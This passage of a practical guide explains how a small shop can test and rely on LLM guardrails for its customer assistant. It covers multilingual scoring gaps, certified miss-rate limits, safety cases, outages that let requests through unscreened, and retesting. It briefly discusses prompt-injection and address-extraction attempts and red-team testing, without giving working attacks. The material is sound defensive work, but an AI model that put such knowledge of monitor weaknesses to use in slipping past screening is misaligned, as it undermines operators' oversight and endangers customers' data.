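### The same policy in two languages

A study by Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, shows why the shop should test each language separately. For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, and translated them into Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 questions in the two languages. Three guardrails then scored every answer twice, once against a policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi.

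The scores should have been the same, but those from one guardrail, Glider, differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers, depending on which model had written them. A pass/fail guardrail based on GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge's scores differed by two points or more for at most two of the 60 answers. But it scored answers up to 1.2 points higher on average than a human reviewer did, so it may have been consistent because it was lenient with everything.

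The study is small. One person provided the human scores, and the researchers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the differences may be random. Still, the shop should try its policy in both English and Polish on the same messages before choosing a version.

The guardrails also approved facts they had no way to check, such as the deadline for an asylum appeal. The shop's guardrail would have the same problem with an invented refund deadline unless it could look up the real one. Mozilla.ai later let 35 conference participants compare guardrails with and without tools such as web search. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* reports that the guardrails' verdicts with and without these tools agreed 90% of the time.

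### A guaranteed limit on misses

A team can also choose a guardrail's settings so that its miss rate stays below a limit with a stated level of confidence. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, showed how to do this for a general language model that follows written instructions to block or allow each message. Many such models return no score, so the team chooses between sets of instructions instead of thresholds. The simpler of the two methods works like this:

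1. The team sets a limit on the miss rate and a confidence level, which was 90% in the experiments.
2. A language model writes 20 candidate sets of instructions, using one set of labelled messages.
3. The team tests each candidate on a separate set and calculates an upper bound on its miss rate.
4. The team discards every candidate whose bound is above the limit. From the rest, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless messages. If none is left, the method certifies nothing.

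For a single candidate that misses 15 of 300 harmful messages, the 90% upper bound on its miss rate is about 7%. But with 20 candidates, one may do well by luck, so the method divides the 10% chance of error by 20, leaving 0.5% for each candidate. The bound for the same 15 misses then rises to about 9%.

The second method repeatedly rewrites the instructions based on test results. In one check, the researchers split a dataset at random 50 times and set the limit at 20%. The method certified a guardrail in 49 of the 50 splits, and all 49 guardrails stayed below the limit on new messages.

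A tighter limit blocks more harmless content. In a test of instructions hidden in documents, tightening the limit from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless documents that got through from 86% to 58% with GPT-4o mini, and from 89% to 78% with GPT-5.4 mini. Few shops could accept either model's result at 10%, and the researchers did not test a lower limit.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

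- Future messages come from the same mix as the test messages, and each one is independent of the others.
- The model and its instructions stay the same.
- The labels are correct.
- Attackers don't adapt to the guardrail.

Even if all these hold, the limit applies to the overall miss rate, so the rate for Polish messages could be far higher. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attacks separately, using up to 100 versions of each of 30 attacks. A guardrail certified at 10% let through one or more versions of at most two attacks (7%). That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the same guardrail blocked 42% of harmless documents.

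A team can limit false positives in a similar way. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) did this for a filter that used Claude Sonnet 4 to detect phishing emails. The filter's false-positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, but its detection rate also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. With the same change, the shop would have about 32,000 fewer false alarms a month and 63 more misses.

Buyers should ask whether a tool's guarantee keeps the error rate below a limit on average or with high probability, a distinction made in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). If the guarantee holds only on average, a team whose test set is unrepresentative by chance may exceed its limit. The high-probability guarantee, which Jawad and colleagues use, is safer when a single failure would be serious, but it usually requires more labelled messages.

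### Writing a safety case

A detection rate is only part of the argument for relying on a guardrail. Engineers can set out the whole argument in a safety case, which the AI Security Institute, citing a British defence standard, describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. The nuclear, defence and car industries have used safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The shop's could fit on one page:

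- **Main claim:** strangers get a customer's address through the assistant at most once a year.
- The database releases an address only to a customer who is logged in to that account.
- The guardrail catches at least 90% of attempts to get around this rule.
- The test messages resemble what strangers actually write.
- The shop tested the version it now runs.
- If somebody finds a way through, staff will notice and fix it within a week.

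Each supporting claim needs evidence. The test of 300 messages doesn't support the claim about the guardrail, because few of those messages were attempts to get an address.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a much larger case for an AI developer. They measure how long skilled testers take to get answers to a set of harmful requests, then estimate how many real attackers would give up sooner. They assume the developer needs a month to fix a problem, so both today's risk and the forecast risk for the coming month have to be below the limit. The shop could run a small version of this test by asking two colleagues to spend an afternoon trying to get a test customer's address. If they succeed in ten minutes, the 95% detection rate should not reassure anyone.

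In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues recommend that one person write the case, others look for flaws in it, and a decision-maker accept or reject it. At the shop, the engineer, the security reviewer and the head of customer service could fill these roles. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet write a complete and correct safety case for the most advanced AI systems, partly because researchers don't know how to quantify confidence in the arguments. The shop's task is easier because most of its case rests on an ordinary login rule.

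### Before relying on the guardrail

The shop has to decide what happens when the guardrail is down. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform can process a request without screening by its guardrail, Model Armor. According to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, this can happen when Model Armor is unavailable or has certain internal errors, so a normal reply doesn't prove that any screening took place. By default, a gateway from the software company MuleSoft rejects the request if its call to Amazon's guardrail fails or takes longer than five seconds, but customers can change this setting.

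If the shop's guardrail is down for eight hours a month and messages go through unchecked, about 11 harmful ones will get through. That may be acceptable for questions about opening hours. For anything involving customer records, the shop should reject requests until the guardrail is back. It should also log every skipped check, because otherwise it could mistake an outage for a period with few harmful messages.

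Somebody also has to read the flags, and a threshold of 0.4 produces 20,930 a month, far too many for the two employees who read conversations. Since customers are only asked to rephrase when a message is flagged, the employees can read all the flags that involve addresses or refunds and a random sample of the rest. They should also read some unflagged messages to find problems the tool missed.

A team should keep another protection in place behind the guardrail. For addresses, this can be the login rule. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries at slipping instructions past major AI models succeeded about half the time. That figure covers models released up to July 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an attacker who can keep trying is still a problem for any filter.

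### When to test again

These changes call for a new test:

| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the guardrail's model | Rerun the saved messages, then test on new ones if the verdicts change |
| The shop changes the assistant's model or instructions | Test the whole system, because the assistant may answer requests it used to refuse |
| The assistant gains a new power, such as issuing refunds | Set new limits first, because a miss may now cost more |
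| The shop enters a new country or adds a language | Collect and label messages from the new customers |
| The shop rewrites its policy | Relabel the messages and choose the threshold again |
| Somebody publishes a wording that gets through | Test that wording and variations on it the same day |

Providers such as AWS update their models automatically, so the shop may not hear about a change. Lee and colleagues note that such a change can invalidate earlier evidence. To check for one, the engineers can rerun the 300 test messages every week. If the guardrail normally gives the same verdict on the same message, even one changed verdict suggests that the provider has updated something. The engineers should still collect new messages every few months, because a guardrail can keep its score on an old test while customers and attackers change.

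### The decision at three levels of consequence

What the shop should do with its results depends on how much harm a miss can cause.

If the assistant only answers general questions, the worst likely outcome is a rude reply. The shop can switch the guardrail on and rely on it for English messages, because even the upper estimate of about 80 misses a month is within the shop's limit. It could then read English conversations once a week instead of every day. It should keep reading Polish conversations every day until it has tested the guardrail on more of them.

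If the assistant can issue refunds, a miss can lead to a wrongful one, but the shop can limit the loss by capping each refund. With a $50 cap, 80 misses a month would cost at most $4,000. If the shop can afford that loss, it can rely on the guardrail for refunds up to the cap. A person should still approve larger ones.

If the assistant can look up addresses, the shop shouldn't rely on the guardrail to protect them. To show that the guardrail misses no more than 0.4% of attempts, the shop would need about 750 attempts without a miss, which would take more than three years to collect at 20 a month. The login rule has to protect the addresses, with the guardrail as an extra safeguard. If the shop can't build that rule, it shouldn't give the assistant access to addresses.

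### Without a test budget

A small team can start by removing any access the assistant doesn't need, which takes little work and reduces the harm whenever a guardrail misses something. It can then pick two or three guardrails that did well in several independent tests. Mozilla.ai's free any-guardrail software lets the team run them all through the same interface.

Sixty harmful messages are enough for a useful first test, though a test this small is better for ruling out a bad guardrail than for proving that a good one is safe. The team can take some of the messages from complaints and write the rest, including some polite ones that sound like routine requests. If a guardrail catches 50 of the 60, its detection rate on messages like these is probably between 72% and 91%, so a team that needs 95% can reject it. If it catches all 60, its miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

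The team should run its chosen tool for a week without acting on the flags, read a sample of them, and then start with a mild response, such as asking customers to rephrase. It should keep its existing protections and read 20 random conversations a week. If a fault affects one conversation in ten, the team has an 88% chance of seeing it in the first week. It would probably never see a leak that happens once in a million messages, so the assistant still shouldn't have access to addresses.
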